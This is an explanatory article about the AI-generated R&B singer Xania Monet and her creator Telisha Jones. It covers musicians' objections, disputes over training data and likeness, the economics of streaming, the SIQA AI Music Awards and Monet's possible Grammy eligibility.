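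Gayle King made the argument more carefully on *CBS Mornings*. Her line "But you can't sing!" went viral, according to MadameNoire's *'But You Can't Sing!'*, but she also asked what Jones would tell singers who had practiced their craft, did their own singing and were struggling to get heard. BET quotes her asking whether Jones had taken a shortcut past them. Jones said she wouldn't call it a shortcut "because I still put in the work". She called AI a tool and an instrument, and said that anything new gets strong reactions.

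If Jones writes her own lyrics, Kehlani is wrong that she does "none" of the work. Many respected songwriters don't sing either. Bernie Taupin has written lyrics for Elton John since 1967, and John composes the music and sings. People don't generally call that a shortcut, but Jones uses software for the composing and singing, the work for which John is credited and paid.

The rapper and singer Baby Tate went further than Kehlani. "This is not creativity. This is covetousness", she wrote in a caption that Rap-Up quotes, adding that people without real talent would now think they deserved a place beside those who have it. Baby Tate assumes that Jones has no talent for words. A reviewer for The Needle Drop also thinks she has none and calls the sentiments in Monet's lyrics clichéd, though many listeners evidently disagree.

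Monet's second album gives critics better evidence. U.S. Catholic's *Xania Monet's AI music highlights our tolerance of fake art* (2026) describes each track as pretty and competently "sung". But the 21 songs have very similar structures, and each opens with gentle piano and crooning hums. Jones contributes to the music mainly by choosing between versions. If she had chosen with great care, she would probably have avoided 21 such similar openings, unless she thought her fans wanted them.

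On CBS, Jones said she still listened to Kehlani's music every day. But according to Complex, a later Monet song plays a clip of Kehlani's criticism while Monet sings "You say I ain't real / You say I don't create".

### Is Monet another Milli Vanilli?

The day after Jones's television interview, the producer Jermaine Dupri, founder of the label So So Def, compared Monet to Milli Vanilli. In a post reprinted in Sam Sylk's *Telisha Jones The Creator And Writer Behind A.I. Singer Xania Monet Speaks*, he asked why the industry was getting ready to accept "people who can't even sing, creating songs for a fake person".

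Milli Vanilli, the pop duo of Fab Morvan and Rob Pilatus, won the Grammy for best new artist in 1990, but they hadn't sung on their records. Their producer, Frank Farian, later admitted that other people had recorded the vocals while the duo lip-synced on stage (V101.9, 2025), and the Grammys took the prize back. The award was for the performers, although Dupri wrote of a "Grammy-winning record", and the deception was worse because they had won it largely for singing they hadn't done.

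| | Milli Vanilli | Xania Monet |
|---|---|---|
| Who appeared in public | Two real men | An AI-generated character |
| Who sang | Other singers | Software |
| What listeners didn't know | That the duo hadn't sung | At first, that no human had sung |
| Who else was in the dark | Grammy voters | At first, some record executives |
| How the truth came out | Farian admitted it after the award | Billboard reported it; Jones later showed her method on television |

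The comparison works best for the first two months of Monet's career, when listeners had little reason to suspect that the woman in the pictures didn't exist. Songfacts says Jones "wasn't upfront" about her with the record industry. The comparison is much weaker for November 2025, because by then the press had been calling Monet an AI artist for seven weeks and Jones had just opened Suno on national television. Some fans still didn't know, though, and Jones did little to correct them when she told King that she looked at Monet as a real person.

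Dupri may have been making a different point, since he wrote after Jones had explained everything. He seemed to be asking why the industry should now openly accept what it once punished. Labeling the record honestly addresses the charge of fraud, but not the objection that singers' rewards should go to people who sing. The Grammys' rules, adopted in 2023, roughly reflect that view. Only human creators can win, so Monet's singing couldn't earn a performance award, although Jones's words might still qualify for a songwriting award.

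Some people who replied to Dupri blamed Auto-Tune, the pitch-correction software, according to Atlanta Black Star's *'Auto-Tune Led Us Here'* (2025). Auto-Tune got audiences used to artificial-sounding voices, but someone still has to sing before it can be applied.

Milli Vanilli's hidden singers were also real people whom the public could later identify. Two of them, John Davis and Brad Howell, went on to make records under their own names. Nobody can identify a singer behind the voice on "How Was I Supposed to Know?", because Suno was trained on a huge number of recordings.

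### Whose voices did Suno learn from?

Kehlani also complained that people can generate finished songs without having to "credit anyone" whose work the software learned from, according to MusicRadar. This complaint is harder to answer than her remark about effort. Suno has admitted training on millions of recordings, and it had no license from the major labels when Jones made *Unfolded*. A model trained on so much popular music must have learned a lot about R&B singing from the musicians now objecting.

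It is much harder to show that Monet's voice belongs to any one of them. K. Michelle said AI people were using the "tones of my voice" and that she would have to find a lawyer, the San Antonio Observer reports. Muni Long pointed to Monet's Apple Music biography, which compares Monet to Long, K. Michelle and Keyshia Cole. But an Apple Music writer chose those names to describe how the songs sound, not to list what Suno trained on or what Jones typed.

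Victoria Monét, the human R&B singer, objected to Xania's name and face. She told Vanity Fair that she found it hard to believe nobody had used her name in a prompt. In TheGrio's *Victoria Monét sounds the alarm on Xania Monet* (2025), she recalls that a friend asked ChatGPT for a picture of "Victoria Monét making tacos" and got someone who looked very like Xania. That suggests the two look alike, but it doesn't show how Jones made the avatar. Victoria Monét's worry that people could confuse the names is stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone used her name in a prompt. Two R&B singers called Monet and Monét are easy to mix up, and the confusion could hurt Victoria Monét's career.

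Photographer Kade Henderson told Be'n Original that Xania Monet's face on the *Unfolded* cover copies her "exact facial features", including her bone structure and ear, and that she has taken legal action (*Creative Artist Kade Henderson Alleges AI Persona XaniaMonet Copied Her Likeness*). The outcome is unclear. Image generators can reproduce a real face, but they can also produce an ordinary one that several people recognize as their own. The fact that Victoria Monét and Henderson both see themselves in the character makes the second explanation a little more likely.

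SZA has made the broader case about race most persistently. When Hallwood signed Jones, she asked why anyone would devalue "our music" and suspected that it wouldn't happen in another genre. In early 2026 she told Spanos, in *SZA Spills*, an interview for i-D magazine: "It's happening disproportionately with Black music." She complained of AI covers of Olivia Dean, a singer who had only recently broken through and couldn't collect the money from them. She was also offended by the kind of Black music AI produced, which she called "Weird, stereotypical struggle music". (She objects to AI on environmental grounds as well, because of pollution in Black and brown neighborhoods.)

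By June 2026 SZA was writing that she hadn't heard a white AI song yet, according to Variety's *SZA Slams 'Disgusting' Artists Using AI*. That overstates it, because an AI country act, Breaking Rust, had topped a Billboard sales chart the previous November, and other AI acts had charted with rock songs. Muni Long's comment that country and pop wouldn't allow AI acts is also overstated. Hallwood's first Suno signing, imoliver, wasn't an R&B singer. But the two women have a better argument about radio and money, because an R&B act set off a bidding war and got onto a radio chart first.

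SZA's remark about stereotypes also fits how music generators work. When Jones asks for "soulful vocals", Suno tends to return the most familiar version of a Black singing style. But Jones based the lyrics of "How Was I Supposed to Know?" on her own loss, even though they could sound like a stock story about an absent father.

Jones is a Black woman who grew up singing in church, so she isn't an outsider to the style. When King asked her on CBS whether a person who isn't Black could create a Black AI artist, Sam Sylk reports, she fell silent and then gave an unsure answer. Capitol Records faced a related problem in 2022, when it dropped the virtual rapper FN Meka days after signing him because critics called the character a racist caricature. Jones is in a much stronger position because she writes about her own family.

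Jones's background doesn't settle who profits, however. Joey La Neve DeFrancesco, a punk musician who co-founded the campaign group United Musicians and Allied Workers, told KQED that record companies had made millions from Black artists for a century without paying them properly. According to the KQED article, Black musicians were among the early users of Suno and its rival Udio, but white executives stood to gain the most. Jones can benefit from a system that still underpays the singers it learned from.

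Her public defenses deal much more with her own effort than with those singers. Suno has offered a partial answer. Its product chief, Jack Brody, wrote that its training data leaves out artists' names and that its models can't reproduce the material they learned from. Leaving SZA's name off a recording doesn't remove her singing from it, though. (A database lists 238 of her songs as AI training material, according to TheGrio (2026), but it doesn't follow that Suno used them.)

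Paying musicians would be a better answer. Robert Kyncl, Warner Music's chief executive, says the company's deal with Suno will create a growing source of income for artists and songwriters (Axios, *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow*, 2026). It is unclear how much an ordinary singer will get, and Jones made her best-known song before the deal.

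### Does Monet take work from human musicians?

Musicians told Richwine and Ross that AI music keeps human artists from getting noticed and takes work from singers, producers, engineers and songwriters. On the first point, Victoria Monét said that people have to rest for eight or nine hours, while an AI artist could keep making songs all night. The singer Chlöe wants AI banned from creative work.

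Jones and her manager, Romel Murphy, deny that they are replacing anyone. "AI doesn't replace the artist", Murphy told CNN's Victor Blackwell in an interview that France quotes. Jones said on CBS that Monet was "never meant to compete with anyone". That may well have been her intention, but a chart has a limited number of places, and when Monet's song took the last one on Adult R&B Airplay, another song missed out.

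Murphy also compared Monet to Michael Jackson and Prince, whose songs young people love though they never had a chance to see either man live. He meant that the music matters more than contact with the performer. But his argument is close to what worries singers, because if listeners don't need a living performer, record companies may not either.

Murphy's label, dai + drm, has both human acts such as Renee Harmoni and AI acts such as Solomon Ray, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Xania Monet manager launches 'multi-million-dollar' JV with Create Music Group*. He wants songwriters "seated at the table, not getting crumbs". That is a reasonable goal, because songwriters often earn little from streaming, but it does less for singers and session players, since an AI act can do without their part of the work.

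Good measurements of what musicians have already lost to AI are hard to find. The most widely quoted number is a December 2024 forecast that 24 percent of music creators' income would be at risk by 2028. It comes from a study commissioned by CISAC, the international body for songwriters' royalty societies, which represents the people who would lose the money. The study assumed that AI music would take about a fifth of streaming services' revenue by then.

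A rough calculation gives some idea of the present scale. Because streaming services mostly pay out of a shared pool, whatever one act gains, the others lose. Consider a singer who made $10,000 from streaming in 2025:

- Monet had about one in 41,000 of the world's streams, which would have cost this singer about 24 cents.
- On Deezer, AI music as a whole gets 1 to 3 percent of streams. At that share, it would cost the singer $100 to $300 if services paid for every play.
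- If services paid only for plays by real people, the loss would be nearer $30.

These are averages, and the real losses may be more concentrated. Monet's streams probably brought in $250,000 to $500,000 in 2025. If people played her ballads instead of Keyshia Cole's or K. Michelle's, a small group of R&B singers lost most of that. If they played her in addition to their usual favorites, the loss was spread thinly across all artists. Play counts can't show which happened. Deezer keeps AI music out of its recommendations, so AI music's share could be higher on other services.

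Lost jobs are even harder to count. Jones made about 65 recordings without hiring a singer, but she probably couldn't have paid singers for most of them, so it would be wrong to count 65 lost sessions. Diplo is a clearer example, because he was already a successful producer before AI, and each vocal he replaces with it could have been a job for a singer. In an April 2026 interview that Variety quotes, he said he no longer needed human voices for his tracks because "I can get the best voice from AI".

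DeFrancesco's group worked with Representative Rashida Tlaib on the Living Wage for Musicians Act, a bill to create a new streaming royalty that only human creators could receive. The bill could be hard to apply to Monet because Jones, a human, wrote the words, but its supporters presumably don't want to pay for a generated voice.

### "A woman who can't say no"

Kadhja Bonet, a Bay Area singer-songwriter, sees a danger beyond lost income. Monet won't get ill from overwork, fight her label for ownership of her music or make a statement that upsets sponsors. "They've created a woman who can't say no", Bonet told KQED. DeFrancesco similarly said on KQED's podcast that an AI artist doesn't complain and can't unionize.

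Bonet's main worry is political. Black musicians have long used their fame to protest. SZA, for example, objected publicly when the White House used one of her songs in a video celebrating immigration agents, and she spoke about it again in her i-D interview. A company could now instead promote a Black artist knowing that she will "never stand up for Black rights". Bonet fears that a few giant companies could end up choosing which ideas listeners hear.

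This is less true of Monet than of an act that a company makes by itself. Monet can't say no, but Jones can refuse to write, argue over her contract, or have Monet sing a protest song. Hallwood also needs Jones's poems, and the publicity about a real person behind Monet has made Jones difficult to replace quietly. An AI singer is also inconvenient for a label because she can't tour or give an interview without a human standing in for her.

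The risk is greater with future AI artists, because a label could use the technology to generate a singer, her songs and her opinions without someone like Jones. Hallwood has invested in Suno. Bonet and several other musicians have taken their music off Spotify, partly because of AI. Bonet would rather build smaller platforms that artists own together, such as Subvert.

### The case for access

Murphy's best argument is that an avatar gives a chance to people without the voice or look that society expects of a singer. Many nominees at the AI Music Awards similarly told Richwine and Ross that they had stories to tell but lacked some of the skills to put them to music.

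This is persuasive because the alternative was expensive. Even at $500 a song, a low price for a singer, a producer and studio time, 65 songs would have cost $32,500. Suno's Pro plan cost about $10 a month in 2025. Without it, most of Jones's poems would very likely never have become songs. Stereogum's writer, who detests the project, concedes that being unable to sing is "a real barrier", but he objects that people like Jones make an industry that extracts value from everyone else look friendly.

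People can also want music-making to be accessible without wanting Suno. Maya Ackerman, a computer scientist and singer, founded a company whose LyricStudio program suggests rhymes and next lines to songwriters who are stuck. Millions of people have used it, but she says investors came to prefer software that replaces musicians. She would like critics to demand tools that "help us, not replace us". Jones's case makes that distinction difficult, because Suno both helps her as a poet and replaces the band she would otherwise need.

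Kaila Love, a hip-hop artist and technology teacher from Richmond, California, draws the line between music and business. She calls AI-generated artists "fake clones", but uses AI to sell her own work. Her system offers fans a free song and then her whole digital catalog for $5. KQED puts Spotify's rate at roughly $0.0035 per stream, so she would need more than 1,400 plays to bring in as much as one of those sales. Using AI this way helps musicians who already have songs to sell, but it wouldn't have helped Jones make hers.

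Some established musicians have welcomed Monet. People of Color in Tech reports that Timbaland told his followers to check out her "Good music", though he also advises Suno and has an AI artist of his own. Jones has come to sound less defensive, saying on the red carpet in November 2026 that AI music was something "people just have to get used to". She may be right, but people who get used to AI music can still expect Suno to pay the singers whose work it trained on.

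The access argument also fits *Unfolded* better than it fits Monet's second album. When Jones made *Unfolded*, she was a poet with no way into the music business. By January 2026 she had a multimillion-dollar record deal and could surely have afforded a singer and a band, although a new singer would have meant giving up the voice her fans knew.

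## What did Monet win at the AI Music Awards, and who voted?

Xania Monet won four of the five awards she was up for at the first AI Music Awards, in Los Angeles in November 2026. Other AI artists chose the winners, so the result shows her standing among people who make the same kind of music, not how her songs compare with those of human singers. Songs like hers can compete with human singers' songs at the Grammys, where the current rules would probably let Jones compete as a songwriter but wouldn't let Monet compete as a singer.

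| Award | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Album of the Year | Won by *Unfolded*, 12 November |
| AI Song of the Year | Won by "How Was I Supposed to Know?", 13 November |
| AI Artist of the Year | Won by Monet, 13 November |
| Best AI R&B Artist | Won by Monet, 13 November |
| Best AI R&B Song | Lost to "Love Notes" by Olivia B Moore |

These results come from Lawrence, who covered the event for his newsletter, Zinstrel. Richwine and Ross mention only the artist, song and album awards, and describe all three as Friday's top prizes. Lawrence reports that the album award came a day earlier, at a conference called the SIQA Summit.

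Monet won song of the year but not best R&B song. If "How Was I Supposed to Know?" was up for both, the most likely explanation is that it faced different rivals in each. Against gospel, country and hip-hop songs, a well-known ballad can win with a modest share of the vote if the other votes are split. In the R&B category, people whose favorite was a gospel song had to pick something else, and more of them may have picked "Love Notes". One of the songs Monet beat for song of the year was a gospel song, Aria Blu's "God Don't Play About Me".

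Lawrence counts 26 awards, 20 on Friday and six at the summit. Previews such as Viply's *Erste AI Music Awards in Los Angeles* (2026) listed 25 categories and 72 competing music projects. The extra award is probably an honorary one for the musician and producer will.i.am. Viply also reports that the rapper Slime Dot and the country act Ava Bently had six nominations each, one more than Monet. Lawrence reports that Slime Dot and Bently won two awards each.

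AI music had won prizes before. In 2025 Scott Templeman, a producer from Washington, DC, won the first Future Sound Award, according to MusicRadar's *I wanted a song Whitney Houston would be proud to sing*. His entry, "Sweetest Illusion", was also an R&B track, composed and produced entirely with AI. The Future Sound judges included the head of AI at Fanvue, a subscription platform for online creators.

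### Who runs the awards?

The Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA) is a company, although its name sounds like that of a professional body. It launched charts of AI songs in January 2026 and added a registry of AI artists and their work in September. Its press release *Inaugural AI Music Awards Coming to Los Angeles This November* (2026) announced the registry and named 1517 Fund, a venture capital firm, as SIQA's backer and Deepgram, which sells voice technology, as one of the awards' sponsors.

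The charts combine streaming, video, social media and airplay data, but artists have to submit their own songs. AI Musicpreneur's *SIQA AI Music Charts Top 100 AI Songs* lists three conditions. Artists must name the AI tools and models they used, credit both human and machine contributions, and not imitate the voice of a real public figure, living or dead. It is unclear whether SIQA applied the same conditions to the awards.

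The registry came with a phone app that recognizes a song much as Shazam does and shows how much of it is AI. The app looks the song up in the registry, so it works best for artists who want people to know. Someone passing off a generated voice as human has no reason to register. SIQA more or less concedes this in its slogan, "Verified, Not Flagged", and leaves catching such people to detectors like Deezer's.

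SIQA sorts songs into three classes, which AI Musicpreneur's *SIQA Classification* sets out:

- **Fully AI-Generated:** AI makes everything, including the melody and lyrics, and a human prompts and selects.
- **AI-Assisted:** a human fills at least one core creative role and AI fills others.
- **Human + AI Hybrid:** the artist uses an AI copy of his or her own voice.

Monet's songs seem to belong in the AI-Assisted class, whose examples include human songwriting with AI production and vocals, if writing the lyrics counts as songwriting. The label is generous for recordings in which Suno generates the melody, instruments and vocals. A singer who performs her own song over a generated backing track would get the same label.

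The breadth of that class also affects SIQA's statistics. In the first quarter of 2026, 19.2 percent of the songs submitted were fully AI-generated. AI Musicpreneur concludes from this that 81 percent of creators "collaborate" with AI. But the 81 percent is a share of songs, not creators, and it includes songs for which a person wrote the lyrics and generated everything else.

### Who voted?

Lawrence said voting was open to verified artists in SIQA's registry, who couldn't vote for their own work. It is unclear how many voted or how SIQA chose the nominees.

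In the first quarter of 2026, 828 artists from 57 countries submitted 1,551 songs to SIQA's charts. That is the best indication of the size of the field, but it isn't a count of voters, since some of those artists may never have registered and others must have joined later. The organization behind the Grammys, by comparison, says it has 30,000 members, though not all of them can vote.

The number of voters matters because a small group is easier to sway. If 200 artists voted, for example, and each of the 72 competing projects had a vote, more than a third of the voters were nominees, and a few dozen friends could decide a category. That would be much harder with several thousand voters.

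A vote by AI artists does have one advantage over a chart, since polish alone shouldn't impress the voters much. Most of them have probably used Suno, which accounted for 90.4 percent of the songs in SIQA's data, and know how easily it produces a clean recording of a sad ballad. Their choice of Monet is therefore reasonable evidence that she stands out among AI acts.

The award is weaker evidence that "How Was I Supposed to Know?" was the best AI song of the year. Before the show, Lawrence had asked whether the artists would vote for the acts that did best on the charts, and he concluded that at the top of the ballot they did. But the voters had seen the charts. The song was 15 months old, and Monet was surely one of the best-known names on the ballot. Some voters may also have wanted to thank Jones, whose record deal and radio entry made AI music look more like a career. Rebel Redeemed 316,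 who won the rock and alternative award, thanked SIQA for helping to "legitimize this space", and few acts have done more than Monet to make AI music legitimate.

Her genre may also have helped. R&B and soul made up 31.7 percent of the submissions to SIQA's charts in that first quarter and held 57.1 percent of the top ten positions. If the voters worked in a similar mix of genres, nearly a third of them worked in hers. Yet the only award she lost was for R&B song, so these voters weren't automatically choosing her whenever she was nominated.

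Monet's team had some ties to the event. Her manager, Romel Murphy, was due to speak on a panel at the summit. On Friday he presented the award for best country artist, for which Monet wasn't nominated. Solomon Ray, an act on Murphy's label, won best music video. Hallwood Media, which signed Monet, also represents will.i.am, who received the first SIQA Visionary Award.

None of this is evidence that anything was wrong with the vote. Presenting one award doesn't give a manager a say in who wins another, and the Visionary Award was an honor outside the competition. AI music is still a small industry, and the same few companies appear in it repeatedly. Publishing the number of votes would help SIQA answer anyone who suspects the vote was unfair.

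### The ceremony

The main show took place at The Mayan, a concert hall and nightclub in downtown Los Angeles. On the red carpet, Jones told Richwine and Ross that she didn't see AI music "going anywhere anytime soon".

Lawrence is sympathetic to the field but frank about the production's problems. Videos started without sound, cues came late, and the hosts announced a presenter who wasn't in the room. The worst moment came as Jones accepted the song of the year award. The show was running late, a line for the nightclub was forming outside, and the closing music started. She kept speaking, but hardly anyone could hear her.

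He liked the performances better, which had to put a singer who doesn't exist on stage. For "Love Notes", Olivia B Moore read a poem, spoke over the track while a dancer performed, and handed out handwritten notes to the audience. She didn't sing or mime. For "Influence", a human performer played Aries Ivory while Eric Bellinger, who runs that AI project, sang live. Jones could easily use Moore's approach, since she is a poet and wouldn't need to sing.

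### Is AI music a genre?

Several presenters and winners argued that AI music takes real artistry and that it is a new genre. The awards are evidence against calling it a genre, since "AI music" describes how people made the songs rather than how they sound. SIQA gave separate prizes for R&B, hip-hop, country, gospel and rock, and a Monet ballad has more in common with a human R&B ballad than with Slime Dot's "Big Slime".

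The hosts, GioVanni Watson and Lana Hout, made a better comparison when they said that people had also once dismissed the synthesizer, the drum machine and Auto-Tune. Musicians later accepted all three, but none of them can write a melody for a poem.

The other half of the argument, that people are behind the songs, is true and sometimes moving. Ava Bently's creator sang as a child, until an operation in 2017 permanently damaged her vocal cords, according to Viply. She told the audience that a year earlier she had been in intensive care after heart surgery. Unlike Jones, who never had the voice that Suno generates for her, Bently's creator is using AI to partly replace a voice she lost.

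The producer Drake Murphy (not Monet's manager) said "The human behind it is real" as he presented the evening's award for best AI hip-hop song, but it went to Slime Dot, whose creator has never come forward. Viply reports that GQ South Africa wrote about Slime Dot as a real woman in May 2026 and later had to add a note explaining that she was an avatar.

Shamielle Alston, who founded a rival awards body, thinks organizers need to say more precisely what they are honoring. In Hypebot's *What Should Music Awards Recognize in the Age of AI?* (2026), she contrasts a person who accepts the first result with one who rewrites the lyrics, rejects dozens of versions and edits the one she keeps. She would ask where the idea came from, who made the important decisions, and who can explain why the finished work sounds as it does. Her Ellison Awards will include AI music directed by humans, so she has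 a stake in how awards treat it.

Jones does very well on Alston's first question, because the idea for "How Was I Supposed to Know?" came from her own childhood. She would have more trouble with the last one, since she can explain why the narrator is sad but probably not why the melody rises where it does. SIQA's three classes don't capture this difference, because they record who filled each role and not how much work it took.

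Before the event, Radio FG's *IA : les artistes ont désormais leur cérémonie* reported that many people had mocked the idea of AI awards, and joined in by suggesting a prize for theft of the year. It then took the awards more seriously and proposed that they also consider whether the AI tools had respected the rights of the musicians whose work they were trained on. SIQA would have found that test hard to apply, because nine in ten of the songs in its data from early 2026 came from Suno, which didn't release its first models with licensed training data until September.

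The results seem to have caused far less argument than Monet's record deal did a year earlier. Musicians who object to AI music can ignore a prize that only AI artists can win much more easily than they could ignore a Grammy nomination for Jones.

### Could Monet's songs win a Grammy?

The Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), which cover the February 2027 ceremony, keep the 2023 rule that only humans can win. They allow AI material in a work, but the human contribution must be "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial) and relevant to the category. A songwriting award requires human work on "the music and/or lyrics", and a performance award requires a human performance.

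The words "and/or" matter a great deal to Jones. A song must have both music and lyrics to enter a songwriting category, but the rule doesn't explicitly require a human to have written both. If she wrote every word, as she says, her contribution is far from trivial. The table shows how the main categories would probably apply to her and Monet.

| Category | What it mainly rewards | Could a Monet release qualify? |
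|---|---|---|
| Song of the Year; Best R&B Song | Songwriting | Probably, with Jones as the nominee |
| Best R&B Solo Performance | Performance | Almost certainly not |
| Record of the Year | Performance, production and engineering | Very unlikely |
| Album of the Year | Performers, producers, engineers and songwriters together | Unclear |
| Best New Artist | The artist's performance | No |
| Songwriter of the Year | A body of songs from one year | Possibly, depending on the credits |

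Best New Artist excludes both of them. Monet isn't human, and the rules bar people who are only songwriters.

Songwriter of the Year requires at least four songs on which the candidate isn't also credited as the artist or producer. Apple Music credits Jones only with the lyrics, so by its credits she has more than enough eligible songs. But she has also claimed the production credits and called Monet an extension of herself. If the Academy accepted either claim, those songs would no longer count.

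The dates don't rule out Monet's best-known song, "How Was I Supposed to Know?", for the 2027 awards, which cover releases from 31 August 2025 to 28 August 2026. Its album, *Unfolded*, came out about three weeks too early, on 8 August 2025, but a track from an older album can still enter the main R&B and general categories if nobody entered it the year before. For the songwriting awards, the song must also have been released or "achieved prominence" for the first time during the period. It topped the R&B sales chart in September 2025, so it seems to qualify. Monet's second album, from January 2026, falls well within the period.

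Another rule prohibits recordings that infringe copyright and lets the Academy judge any allegation of infringement. Someone could try to use the lawsuits against Suno to challenge a Monet song, but the rule refers to copyrighted work that a recording contains, while the lawsuits are mostly about the recordings Suno trained on.

The Academy hasn't set a technical or numerical standard for how much human work is enough, according to We Rave You's *Recording Academy Addresses AI Concerns in Its New Guidelines* (2026). It can ask for more information about an entry and disqualify one at its own discretion. When the rule was new, its chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., told Variety that there would be no award for "someone who just prompted AI", as quoted by MyJoyOnline. Jones has a good answer to that, but she might have to show her drafts. None of the Academy's latest changes, announced in June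 2026 in *Changes Reflect Annual Member-Driven Process And Today's Growing Music Ecosystem* (2026), concerned AI.

Winning a Grammy would be much harder than qualifying for one. The voters are artists, producers, songwriters and engineers, according to the Recording Academy's *Grammy 101*, and many of them do the jobs that Suno does on Monet's records. Academy members and registered companies, which can include record labels, may submit entries, so Hallwood could have submitted the song, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The Academy was due to announce its nominees on 16 November, three days after Jones collected her awards at The Mayan.

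The ARIA Awards, Australia's main music prizes, are stricter. AI-generated music is ineligible, and musicians may use only legal AI tools, according to PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*. A Monet song would presumably be ineligible even though Jones writes the lyrics, because the lead vocal is AI-generated.
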